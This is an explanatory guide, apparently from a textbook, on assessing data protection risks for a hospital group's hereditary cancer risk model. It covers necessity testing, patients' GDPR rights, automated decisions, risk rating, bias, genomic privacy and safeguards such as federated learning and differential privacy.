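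The hospital group can get evidence by training several versions of the model and comparing them. Suppose the 12,000 patients with genomes include 250 known carriers of high-risk variants. The group tests each version on every carrier, using a copy trained without that person's data. It gives the model only the medical record, because few new patients will have a genome on file. Each version flags 4 per cent of patients, since a version could otherwise find more carriers by flagging more people. The results below are invented.

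| Option | Carriers found, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| As planned: 60,000 patients, 12,000 whole genomes | 225 |
| Half the data: 30,000 patients, 6,000 whole genomes | 210 |
| 60,000 patients, genomes reduced to a panel of cancer genes | 213 |
| Synthetic records only | 190 |
| No model: a family history questionnaire | 130 |

Using 30,000 patients instead of 60,000 would mean missing 15 more carriers. That is a good reason to use all 60,000, but the group should also test 45,000, because the gain may level off before 60,000. A supplier that says only that "more data is better" has not shown necessity.

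The panel version finds 12 fewer carriers than the planned one, which could be luck. To check, the group should look only at carriers whom one version finds and the other misses. Suppose the planned version finds 18 whom the panel version misses, and the panel version finds 6 whom the planned one misses. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably real.

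Even so, the result does not prove that the model needs whole genomes. Panels mostly cover the coding parts of selected genes and can miss other variants, so some carriers may have been mislabelled in the training data. The hospitals' laboratory could correct this by analysing the whole genomes itself and passing on only whether each patient carries a high-risk variant. If a version trained on those labels also finds about 225 carriers, the group cannot justify putting 12,000 whole genomes into the training data, unless it can show that using them directly improves the scores of patients whose genomes have been sequenced. The group should run this version before any other that uses genomes, and until then the DPIA should record the need for whole genomes as unproven.

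Synthetic records describe artificial patients and are generated to resemble real records. Someone usually has to train the generator on real records, so using it does not avoid processing them. Generators also tend to reproduce common patterns better than rare ones, which is a serious weakness when 1 patient in 100 is a carrier. The supplier could still use synthetic records to build and debug its software before it receives any real ones.

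The questionnaire needs far less data, but in this example it finds only about half of the carriers. Offering all 25,000 new patients a genetic test would find nearly all carriers but create genetic data about everyone. Neither option makes the model unnecessary, but the DPIA should describe both and explain why the group rejected them.

These comparisons use patient data, but the DPIA has to come before the processing. The group can deal with this by approving the project in stages. It would start with published results from similar models, then approve a trial on 15,000 records, and add more records only if the trial meets a target written down in advance. The template allows this kind of conditional approval.

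### Are the benefits worth it?

A project can be necessary for its purpose and still place too great a burden on patients. The template's proportionality test compares the project's benefits to patients, the organisation and society with its effects on people's rights.

In a typical year the model would find 225 carriers, 95 more than the questionnaire. It would also give high scores to about 775 people who carry no high-risk variant, so fewer than one high score in four would be correct. Most of those 775 would learn from a genetic test that they are not carriers, after some weeks of worry. The 25 carriers with low scores might never learn that they are carriers. The model would use the records of 60,000 people, most of whom would not benefit themselves.

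The group needs evidence that closer screening helps the kinds of carriers the model finds, and enough appointments to offer it, because finding a carrier does not by itself prevent cancer. If the clinics can see only 500 of the 1,000 high-scoring patients, roughly half of the benefit is lost, but the hospitals still score all 25,000 patients.

The scoring looks proportionate if there is enough clinic capacity and a genetic test promptly follows each high score. The case for training on whole genomes is much weaker for the reasons above.

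### What patients must know, and their rights in a trained model

The hospitals collected the records for care, so under Article 13(3) GDPR they must tell patients about the new purpose before training starts. Article 14 has an exemption for when informing people would take disproportionate effort, but it only covers data obtained from someone other than the patient, so a hospital cannot rely on it to reuse what patients told it directly. The Digital Omnibus proposal would add a similar exemption to Article 13 for research.

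The group should therefore tell the 60,000 patients, by letter or through the hospitals' patient portal, that a named supplier will help train a cancer-risk model on their records. A poster in the waiting room would not reach someone whose last visit was in 2019. New patients need to know that a model will score them, what a high score leads to, and that a low score does not rule out hereditary cancer.

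The template groups several rights together, such as rectification with erasure. The data protection officers of the six EU bodies want each right assessed separately, partly because some do not always apply. For example, patients can object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, but if it is based on consent, they withdraw their consent instead.

- **Access.** Patients can obtain their records and scores. They can also ask whether their records were in the training data, so the group needs a list of who was.
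- **Rectification.** A patient can correct a wrong input, such as a mother's cancer recorded as a grandmother's, and the hospital should then run the score again. A 12 per cent risk does not become inaccurate because the patient stays healthy.
- **Erasure.** The hospital can delete a patient's record from the training copy and still keep the medical file that the law requires. Article 17(3) allows it to refuse if deletion would seriously impair research, but removing one record from 60,000 rarely would.
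- **Objection.** The group should offer a simple opt-out before training, when honouring it costs almost nothing.

Deleting a record after training does not remove its influence on the model's weights. If the group treats the model as personal data, as it should on the evidence so far, patients' rights extend to the weights. Retraining for every request would be expensive. If 1 per cent of the patients, or 600 people, asked to leave during a year, the group could delete their records from the training copy within a month, the GDPR's normal deadline for acting on a request, and leave them out of the next annual version. Some of those records would then still influence the weights for almost a year. A regulator might accept that for a model with little measurable leakage, but probably not for one that reproduces patient data.

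### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 GDPR restricts solely automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 9 of Convention 108+ contains a similar rule. Two Court of Justice judgments on credit scoring help show when a score counts as such a decision and what explanation the person can then demand.

The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) began when a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court rejected that argument for cases where the lender draws strongly on the score, because otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to applicants and the bank usually could not.

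The argument for applying this to hospitals is that patients, too, may depend on a score that nobody around them can explain. The argument against is that a hospital is responsible for both the score and the decision, so there is not the same gap as between two companies. The Court also left open how strongly someone must rely on a score. A cautious hospital should assume that Article 22 applies if its doctors routinely follow the scores.

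The group could test whether its doctors exercise judgement by giving them 50 cases, 10 of them with deliberately wrong scores. If the doctors correct eight of the 10, they are exercising judgement, but if they correct only one, the model's scores are in effect determining the decisions. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that doctors exercise judgement, because they should usually agree with a good model. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result.

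Low scores are a bigger problem for the group. A doctor reviews the 1,000 high scores each year, but no one reviews the other 24,000 patients, who are not offered closer screening. Reviewing all 25,000 at ten minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, or two to three full-time doctors. It would take less of doctors' time to use the model only to add patients to the screening list. Doctors would continue to refer people based on family history or symptoms, and a low score would never cancel a referral. A patient with a low score would then be no worse off than before the model existed, so it would be hard to describe the effect as significant. This works only if doctors keep referring low-scoring patients, which the group should check.

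If Article 22 applies, the group may lose its preferred legal ground. Article 22(4) permits automated decisions based on health or genetic data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, so the care exception is not enough. Patients could also demand human review, give their own view and contest the decision.

The people affected could also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might. A company that claims a trade secret must give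 the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

A patient with a high score might be told that having two relatives with ovarian cancer raised the score above the cut-off, and that with only one it would have stayed below. The group has to check such statements by changing the input and running the model again, since a plausible medical reason may have played no part in the score. It also needs a contract that gives it enough access to do this. If a supplier refuses to let a hospital explain the scores, the hospital may be unable to use the product lawfully.

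## Assess the risks to patients and their relatives

Article 35(7)(c) GDPR requires a DPIA to assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects. A risk is a possible event and its effect on people. Under recital 76, the controller should consider both its likelihood and its severity. Recital 75 lists discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation and loss of professional secrecy among the possible consequences (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Recital 71 deals with errors in profiling and with discrimination based on genetic or health status.

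This part of the DPIA should cover harm to patients and their relatives, not fines, lawsuits or bad press. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) classes those as compliance risks, which an organisation should manage separately. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, comes close to mixing the two kinds of risk, because it defines the harmful event as a breach of data protection rules and treats compliance as a proxy for protecting people. That definition suits engineers, who can test for many breaches, but a hospital needs a wider one, because a cancer model can comply with the whole GDPR and still miss a cancer in a patient who later dies.

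### Rating severity and likelihood

The EDPB expects controllers to explain what each level means in whichever rating method they choose. The CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) offers a widely used method that rates severity and likelihood on four levels each. It illustrates likelihood with the theft of paper files.

| Level | Severity for the person | Examples of harm | Likelihood | Where the paper files are |
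|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | A few inconveniences, easily overcome | Annoyance, lost time | Does not seem possible | A room with a badge reader and an access code |
| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences, overcome with some difficulty | Dearer insurance, minor illness, strained relationships | Seems difficult | A room with a badge reader |
| 3. Significant | Serious consequences, overcome with real difficulty | Job loss, depression, worse health after improper care | Seems possible | Offices beyond a reception desk |
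| 4. Maximum | Possibly irreversible consequences that the person may not overcome | Death, lasting illness, loss of family ties | Seems extremely easy | A public lobby |

The assessor picks the closest level on each scale, taking existing and planned controls into account, then adjusts it. Severity may go up if people are easy to identify from the data or if the data reach many recipients. Likelihood may go up if the system is open to the internet or connected to many others. The EDPB's explainer also treats a very large number of data subjects, and their vulnerability as patients, as aggravating factors.

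The EDPS guidance includes a matrix that turns the two levels into one rating.

| Severity | If unlikely | If likelihood is low | If likelihood is high | If likelihood is very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

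The guidance describes risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, but its matrix gives severity more weight. An unlikely event with very significant consequences rates "very high", while a very likely event with very limited consequences rates only "medium". The EDPB's explainer also states that a very severe risk may be unacceptable however rare it is. However, almost any clinical tool could contribute to a death in some chain of events, so a hospital that applied the matrix's last row literally would rate nearly everything "very high".

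The CNIL's likelihood scale has a different problem. It measures how easily someone or something could exploit a weakness in a system, which works for theft but not for a model's mistakes. A model misses patients without anyone attacking it. For the cancer model, the hospital group could define likelihood by how often it expects the harm to occur:

- unlikely: less than once in ten years
- low: less than once a year
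- high: one to nine times a year
- very high: ten times a year or more

The assessment must also specify whether a likelihood applies to one patient or to the whole group. If the model misses 50 of 25,000 patients a year, each patient has a 1 in 500 chance of being missed, but it is practically certain that the model will miss somebody. Kloza and colleagues list one common flaw in DPIAs as describing consequences that are certain to occur as mere risks.

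### The objection that the scores are subjective

Two careful people can rate the same risk differently. Recital 76 calls for an objective assessment, but Kloza and colleagues argue that no assessment can be fully objective. Assessors often lack data, differ in how much risk they tolerate, and tend to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) adds the mathematical objection that a matrix with a few broad levels can assign the same rating to risks of very different sizes. On the frequency scale above, a harm that affects ten patients a year and one that affects a thousand both count as "very high".

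Kloza and colleagues reply that the law requires reasonable effort, not perfect foresight, so a controller is not liable merely because it failed to predict a harm. They also propose a shared database of possible consequences, with tags such as the type of data subject, so that assessors have a list to start from. This would help assessors find risks but not rate them. SYNTHEMA's *The Role of Automated Privacy Risk Assessment in Trustworthy Medical AI* (2026), from an EU-funded project on synthetic data for blood diseases, describes workshops on semi-automated tools for carrying out and reviewing DPIAs. It gives no results on whether the tools make ratings more consistent.

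A simpler remedy is to write the expected numbers next to each rating, so that a reader who disagrees with the rating can still use the numbers. The group could also ask a geneticist, a security engineer and a patient representative to rate each risk separately before they discuss it. If one chooses "limited" and another "maximum", they are probably imagining different events. The group should not copy its supplier's ratings. The EDPS declined to rank the AI risks in its guidance because likelihood and severity depend too much on the context.

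### Disclosure, insurance and employment

The 60,000 patients in the training data mainly face the risk of disclosure. In 2020, an attacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, published some of the records and then emailed patients individually to demand a ransom. The CNIL's scale puts blackmail at level 3. A leaked cancer record can reveal an illness that someone has kept from an employer or a partner, though it may embarrass people less than therapy notes. Someone could also use the trained model to find out that a person was a patient, as the membership test for the group's model showed.

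Disclosure can lead an employer to deny someone a job even when the information is about a relative. In 2003, the German state of Hesse refused to make a young teacher a permanent civil servant because her father had Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. She had a 50 per cent chance of having inherited it and did not want to be tested. A court in Darmstadt ruled in her favour the following year.

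It is harder to say how often insurers misuse genetic information. In *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard (2013) reviewed the research and found no irrefutable evidence of a systemic problem, except for Huntington's disease. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may not learn why an insurer refused them, and the review predates routine AI risk scores. National laws also differ on what insurers may ask.

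Most of the group's high scores are wrong, so a patient who applies for life insurance after a high score but before the genetic test may have to disclose a risk that does not exist, if national law lets the insurer ask.

### Wrong and missed diagnoses

A model often performs worse in a new hospital than in its developer's tests. In the best-known example, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a large American supplier of medical record software. The study compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the flagged stays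 involved sepsis. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported at least 0.76. Epic has since revised the model, so the example is now mostly of historical interest.

The hospital group should expect some decline too. Its model found 225 of the 250 known carriers in earlier tests, but those carriers had all attended genetics clinics and probably had unusually complete family histories on file. The group's risk assessment therefore uses more cautious figures of 80 per cent sensitivity (the share of carriers flagged) and 95 per cent specificity (the share of non-carriers not flagged). The group set the cut-off so that 4 per cent of test patients scored high, but the same cut-off can flag a larger share of new patients.

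Of the 25,000 new patients a year, 250 carry a high-risk variant and 24,750 do not.

- The model finds 80 per cent of the 250 carriers, or 200, and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 24,750 others, or about 1,238.
- It flags about 1,438 patients in total, so the chance that a flag is right is 200 / 1,438, or 14 per cent.

In general, the chance that a flag is right, called the positive predictive value, is

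PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who are carriers. False alarms outnumber correct flags by six to one because there are 99 non-carriers for each carrier. If specificity rose to 98 per cent, false alarms would fall to 495 and the chance that a flag is right would double to 29 per cent. If only 1 patient in 200 were a carrier, with the original specificity, the chance would fall to 7 per cent.

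Among patients with low scores, about 1 in 470 is a carrier, compared with 1 in 100 before scoring. A low score therefore makes a variant less likely but does not rule it out. Overall accuracy is again a poor guide, because this model is right for about 95 per cent of patients, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right for 99 per cent.

A false alarm is much less severe than a missed carrier. It usually means some weeks of worry and a blood test, which fits level 2 on the CNIL's scale. A missed carrier may develop a cancer that closer screening would have caught early, which puts the worst outcome at level 4. Kuchenbaecker and colleagues (2017), in *Risks of Breast, Ovarian, and Contralateral Breast Cancer for BRCA1 and BRCA2 Mutation Carriers*, estimated that about 70 per cent of women with a harmful variant in either gene develop breast cancer by the age of 80.

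### Unequal accuracy between groups

An acceptable average can conceal poor results for a minority. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

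Newer models can have similar problems. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested AI models on chest X-rays from five datasets. The models missed disease more often in marginalised groups, especially Black women, and the gaps were larger than those of the radiologists in the study. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, changing the patient's social or demographic description but not the clinical details. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy, and mental health assessments more often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients.

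A further cause is that genetics researchers have studied some populations far more than others. *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (Martin et al., 2019) reports that about 79 per cent of participants in genome-wide studies were of European descent. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, were on average 4.5 times less accurate in people of African ancestry than in Europeans. The group's model looks for rare variants with large effects, so this figure does not apply to it directly, but its training data may also underrepresent some populations.

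Suppose 2,500 of the new patients belong to a minority-ancestry group in which the model finds only 60 per cent of carriers. The share of carriers and the model's specificity are the same as for everyone else.

| | Minority-ancestry group | Other patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,500 | 22,500 | 25,000 |
| Carriers | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Carriers found | 15 | 185 | 200 |
| Carriers missed | 10 | 40 | 50 |
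| Share of carriers missed | 40% | 18% | 20% |
| False alarms | 124 | 1,114 | 1,238 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 11% | 14% | 14% |

The minority group makes up 10 per cent of patients and 20 per cent of the missed carriers. Its members are about as likely as everyone else to get a false alarm, but less likely to benefit.

The group could easily miss this difference. The 250 known carriers in its training data may include 25 or fewer from the minority. If the model finds 15 of 25, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 41 to 77 per cent, so it could be failing seriously or performing almost normally. If the hospitals did not record ancestry, the DPIA should rate the risk as if the gap were real, because a lack of data about a minority is not evidence that the model works for it.

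### Clinicians who rely too much on the model

A doctor who reviews a model's output does not always catch its errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

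Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan to receive either correct advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 85 per cent with correct advice and 73 per cent with the flawed advice. The cases were written exercises, so the effect could differ with real patients, when doctors may be more careful or more tired.

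Doctors may also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

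Patients who use AI directly may be worse at identifying a condition than the model is on its own. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Language models on their own identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. Even so, the operator of a symptom chatbot cannot assess the risk to users from the model's own test scores.

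For the hospital group, reliance on the model is most dangerous when a doctor drops a referral because of a low score. Suppose that doctors would have referred 20 of the 50 missed carriers because of their family history, but decide against it in half of these cases after seeing a low score. Ten carriers a year would then miss a genetic test that they would have had without the model. Doctors would still refer the other ten, and the remaining 30 would have gone unnoticed anyway. The DPIA should list the ten who miss the test separately from the 30 whom the model merely fails to help, because the model harms only the ten.

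### What is particular to genomes

Leaked genomic data can harm a patient decades later because a genome, unlike a patient number, cannot be replaced. The harm may also grow as researchers learn what more variants mean, since a variant that was uninformative when the data was stolen may later turn out to indicate a serious disease risk. Mersch and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing*, examined results from 1.45 million people tested by one American laboratory. The laboratory had since reclassified about a quarter of the variants of uncertain significance that it had reported to patients, mostly as harmless.

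A change in what a genetic result means can also reveal old mistakes. In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai and colleagues (2016) examined variants that laboratories had linked to an inherited heart disease. Patients of African ancestry had received positive results based on several variants that were later found to be harmless and common among Black Americans. The researchers calculated that including even a small number of Black Americans in the original comparison groups would probably have prevented the errors. If the hospital group trains its model on an outdated classification, the model will repeat it.

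A patient's genome also reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to a test. If a woman carries a BRCA1 variant that her father does not have, her mother is almost certainly a carrier. Each parent, full sibling or child of a carrier typically has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the same variant. If the 200 carriers found each year each have four such living relatives, about 400 of those 800 relatives would be carriers.

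Many relatives will be glad to know, because they can then have their own test and screening. The model's errors deprive others of that chance. On the same assumption, the 50 carriers it misses have 200 close relatives, about 100 of them carriers. But some relatives would prefer not to know, and a family may struggle to keep the news from them once one member starts preventive treatment. The news can also reveal that a presumed father is not the biological one.

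The breach at 23andMe, an American consumer DNA company, shows how an attack on one person's account can expose relatives' data. In 2023, attackers got into about 14,000 accounts using passwords that customers had reused from other websites. They then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to collect information about some 6.9 million people. The UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £2.31 million in June 2025. By then, 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy and put the business up for sale, including its customers' genetic data.

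### Are relatives data subjects?

A relative is a data subject if the hospital holds information that relates to them and can identify them. Family history is the clearest case. An entry such as "mother, breast cancer at 41" in a named patient's file is health data about the mother, because anyone who knows the patient can work out who she is. If she has died, the GDPR no longer protects her (recital 27), though the entry still gives information about her living children.

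It is less clear whether a patient's genome is also the personal data of a sister who is not mentioned in the file. *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, supports the view that it is. The Court of Justice held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and that the same information can relate to several people. *Lindenapotheke* also supports this view, because the Court accepted uncertain inferences about health. The argument against is that this reasoning has no obvious limit. A genome contains a little information about every third cousin, and it would be absurd to give all of them a right of access.

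In its 2004 working document on genetic data, the Article 29 Working Party did not settle what rights relatives have. It suggested that they could either be data subjects with full rights or have a separate, more limited right to information. A year earlier, Iceland's Supreme Court had considered the case of a woman who wanted to keep her dead father's medical records out of a planned national database. The court accepted that she had an interest of her own, because the records could reveal inherited traits that she might share.

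Giving relatives full rights would also create problems for patients. If the group had to inform a patient's sister that it was processing data about her, the notice could reveal the patient's diagnosis. Article 14(5)(d) removes this duty where professional secrecy requires the data to remain confidential, and Article 15(4) prevents one person's right to a copy of their data from harming others.

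The group can complete its DPIA without deciding whether relatives are data subjects. Article 35(7)(d) requires the planned measures to take account of the rights and interests of "data subjects and other persons concerned", which covers relatives either way. The safest course is to treat parents, siblings and children as data subjects, and to assess the effects on more distant relatives without assuming that each has full rights.

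### Patients who stay away

Some people protect their privacy by avoiding care or by telling doctors less. In a survey of 3,959 American adults, about 12 per cent said they had withheld information from a healthcare provider because of security concerns (Agaku and colleagues, 2014, *Concern about security and privacy, and perceived control over collection and use of health information*). Respondents may have overstated or forgotten such things, and American patients had more reason than most Europeans to fear losing insurance.

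Withholding family history from a hereditary cancer model can harm patients even if they still come to the hospital. Someone who leaves out a sister's ovarian cancer because a software company will see the record may receive a falsely low score. This is hard to quantify before the model is in use, but a million people opted out of NHS Digital's plans for family doctors' records, which suggests that the group assessing the risk should not rate it as negligible.

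### The group's initial ratings

The table uses the CNIL's severity levels, the frequency scale above and the EDPS matrix, in which "very significant" corresponds to the CNIL's "maximum". It shows what the EDPB calls the inherent risk, which reflects the measures already in the group's design, such as coded training records, a hospital login and a doctor's review of high scores, but no additional safeguards. The ratings for model errors follow from the calculations, while those for leaks, insurance and withheld information rest largely on judgement. The two highest ratings are for patients the model misses when it works as designed, so better security would not reduce them.

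| Risk | Who is affected | Severity | Likelihood | Initial rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low score leads a doctor to drop a referral, and a cancer is found late | About 10 carriers a year, and their relatives | Maximum | Very high | Very high |
| The model misses carriers of minority ancestry more often | 10 of 25 carriers a year | Maximum | Very high | Very high |
| A false alarm causes worry and an unnecessary test | About 1,238 patients a year | Limited | Very high | High |
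| Someone steals or leaks records and genomes | Up to 60,000 patients, and their relatives | Significant | Low | High |
| An insurer or employer uses a score or a relative's result | Patients and relatives | Significant | Unlikely to low | Medium to high |
| A relative learns of a risk they did not want to know about | Some of about 800 close relatives a year | Limited | Very high | High |
| A patient withholds information or avoids care | Unknown | Limited | High | High |
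| Someone learns from the model that a person was a patient | Patients in the training data | Limited | Low | Medium |

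## Choose safeguards and decide whether to go ahead

Article 35(7)(d) GDPR requires a DPIA to set out the measures planned to address the risks, including safeguards, security measures and ways to demonstrate compliance. Most measures lower only one or two risks, so the controller should list each measure beside the risks it addresses. For each measure, the DPIA should also name the person responsible, the deadline and the evidence that would show it works.

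### Pseudonymisation

Replacing names and patient numbers with codes makes a leaked record harder to connect to a person. It barely reduces a model's accuracy, because names are rarely useful as input. Someone still has to guard the list that links codes to patients.

As with IQVIA's databases, the rest of the record can still identify people. In 2016 the Australian government published coded billing records for about 2.9 million patients. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague showed in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that a few publicly known facts, such as the dates of operations or births, could identify individuals, including several public figures.

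Doctors' letters are harder to code than tables because a name can appear anywhere in the text. *Deidentifying Medical Documents with Local, Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models* (Wiest and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that run on a hospital's own computers. On 250 clinical letters, the best model removed about 99 per cent of the identifying characters. Even so, if one letter in 200 still contained a name, 60,000 letters would expose 300 patients. The hospital group should leave letters out of the training data unless the model clearly needs them.

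### Access control and secure environments

Access control limits who can open which records, and logs record who opened them. These controls mainly reduce leaks and snooping by staff. In 2019 the Dutch supervisory authority fined the Haga hospital in The Hague 460,000 euros after dozens of employees had looked at a well-known patient's file without good reason. A court later reduced the fine to 350,000 euros. The hospital had not checked its logs regularly or required a second login factor. Both controls are inexpensive, although someone has to spend time reading the logs.

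A secure environment protects records further, because analysts work on a remote system from which they cannot download them. EU health data law will require such environments for some uses. *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson and colleagues, 2020) analysed the records of 17 million adults in England without moving them from the data centre that already held them. The main drawback is delay, since staff must check every result before releasing it.

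Those checks work well for a table of averages but badly for a trained model, because nobody can tell from reading millions of weights whether they contain a patient's data. GRAIMATTER, a British research project, therefore recommended in 2022 that secure environments run simulated attacks on a model before releasing it. The hospital group could let its supplier train the model inside such an environment and release only versions that pass a membership test.

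### Federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines these changes and returns an improved model, and the cycle repeats. No one has to build a central database, so a thief who breaks into one system can steal less data.

The loss of accuracy from federated learning can be small. *Efficacy of federated learning on genomic data* (Kolobkov et al., 2024) tested models that predicted a physical trait from UK Biobank genomes and ancestry from genomes in another collection. The federated models performed close to models trained on pooled data, even when the sites held data from quite different populations. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati et al., 2022) describes a brain tumour model trained across 71 sites that would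 have struggled to pool their scans.

However, an attacker who intercepts the weight changes may be able to reconstruct some of the training records. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh et al., 2023) found that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic conditions, but it also presented an attack that worked under more realistic conditions. The finished model can also leak as much training data as any other model.

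Federated learning is probably not worth the effort for three hospitals in one group. Each site would need its own computing power and identically formatted data, and the engineers could not look at odd records to find out why the model fails. Like federated learning, a shared secure environment would keep the records away from the supplier. Federated learning becomes more attractive if hospitals in other countries join.

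### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a result about whether one person's record contributed to it. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε protects people better. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) describes the usual method, in which the software caps how far each record can shift the weights at each step and then adds random noise.

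The definition limits what an attacker can conclude. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that a person is in the data, after seeing the model, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities above. That ratio is at most e^ε, so

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

For the resident of the hospitals' region who has a 1 per cent chance of being among the 12,000 training genomes, the prior odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. With ε = 1, the posterior odds are at most 2.718 × 0.0101 = 0.0275, a probability of about 2.7 per cent (0.0275 / 1.0275). With ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the posterior odds can reach 30.1 and the probability 97 per cent. The last column below starts from a prior probability of 20 per cent, for an attacker who already knows that someone is among the 60,000 training records.

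| ε | e^ε | Highest probability from a 1% prior | Highest probability from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 40% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 17% | 83% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.9% |

The guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore weak, since it allows an attacker to become almost certain that someone was in the data. Known attacks usually learn much less than the bound allows, which assumes an attacker who may know every other record. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller and colleagues found that even very large values of ε stopped attacks that reconstruct training images, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Their result concerns reconstruction, and finding out whether someone was in the data is easier. A DPIA should report ε as well as the results of attacks on the real model, because the bound will still hold if better attacks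 appear later.

The bound can also be used to find the ε that would stop a given attack. The membership test in the group's earlier calculation flagged 10 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of outsiders, a ratio of 100. Because e^4.6 is about 100, any ε below 4.6 would rule out a test with that ratio. With ε = 1 and the same false positive rate, a test could flag at most 0.27 per cent of members, or 33 people instead of 1,200. Most practical methods add a second parameter, δ (delta), which allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. A developer should set δ far below one divided by the number of patients.

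Differential privacy gives weaker protection when the training data includes a person's relatives. The guarantee covers one person's record, and for a family of three the exponent rises from ε to 3ε. *Differential privacy under dependent tuples* (Almadhoun, Ayday and Ulusoy, 2020) showed that an attacker can use the similarity between relatives' genomes to infer more than the stated ε suggests.

Differential privacy makes models less accurate, which can harm patients. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) examined models that set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from a patient's genes, and found that an attacker could use such a model to predict a patient's genetic markers. Values of ε small enough to prevent this made the doses so much worse that simulated patients suffered more strokes, bleeding and deaths. Training on more data can reduce the loss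 of accuracy. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2024) reported little overall loss in models trained on more than 190,000 chest X-rays, although accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses.

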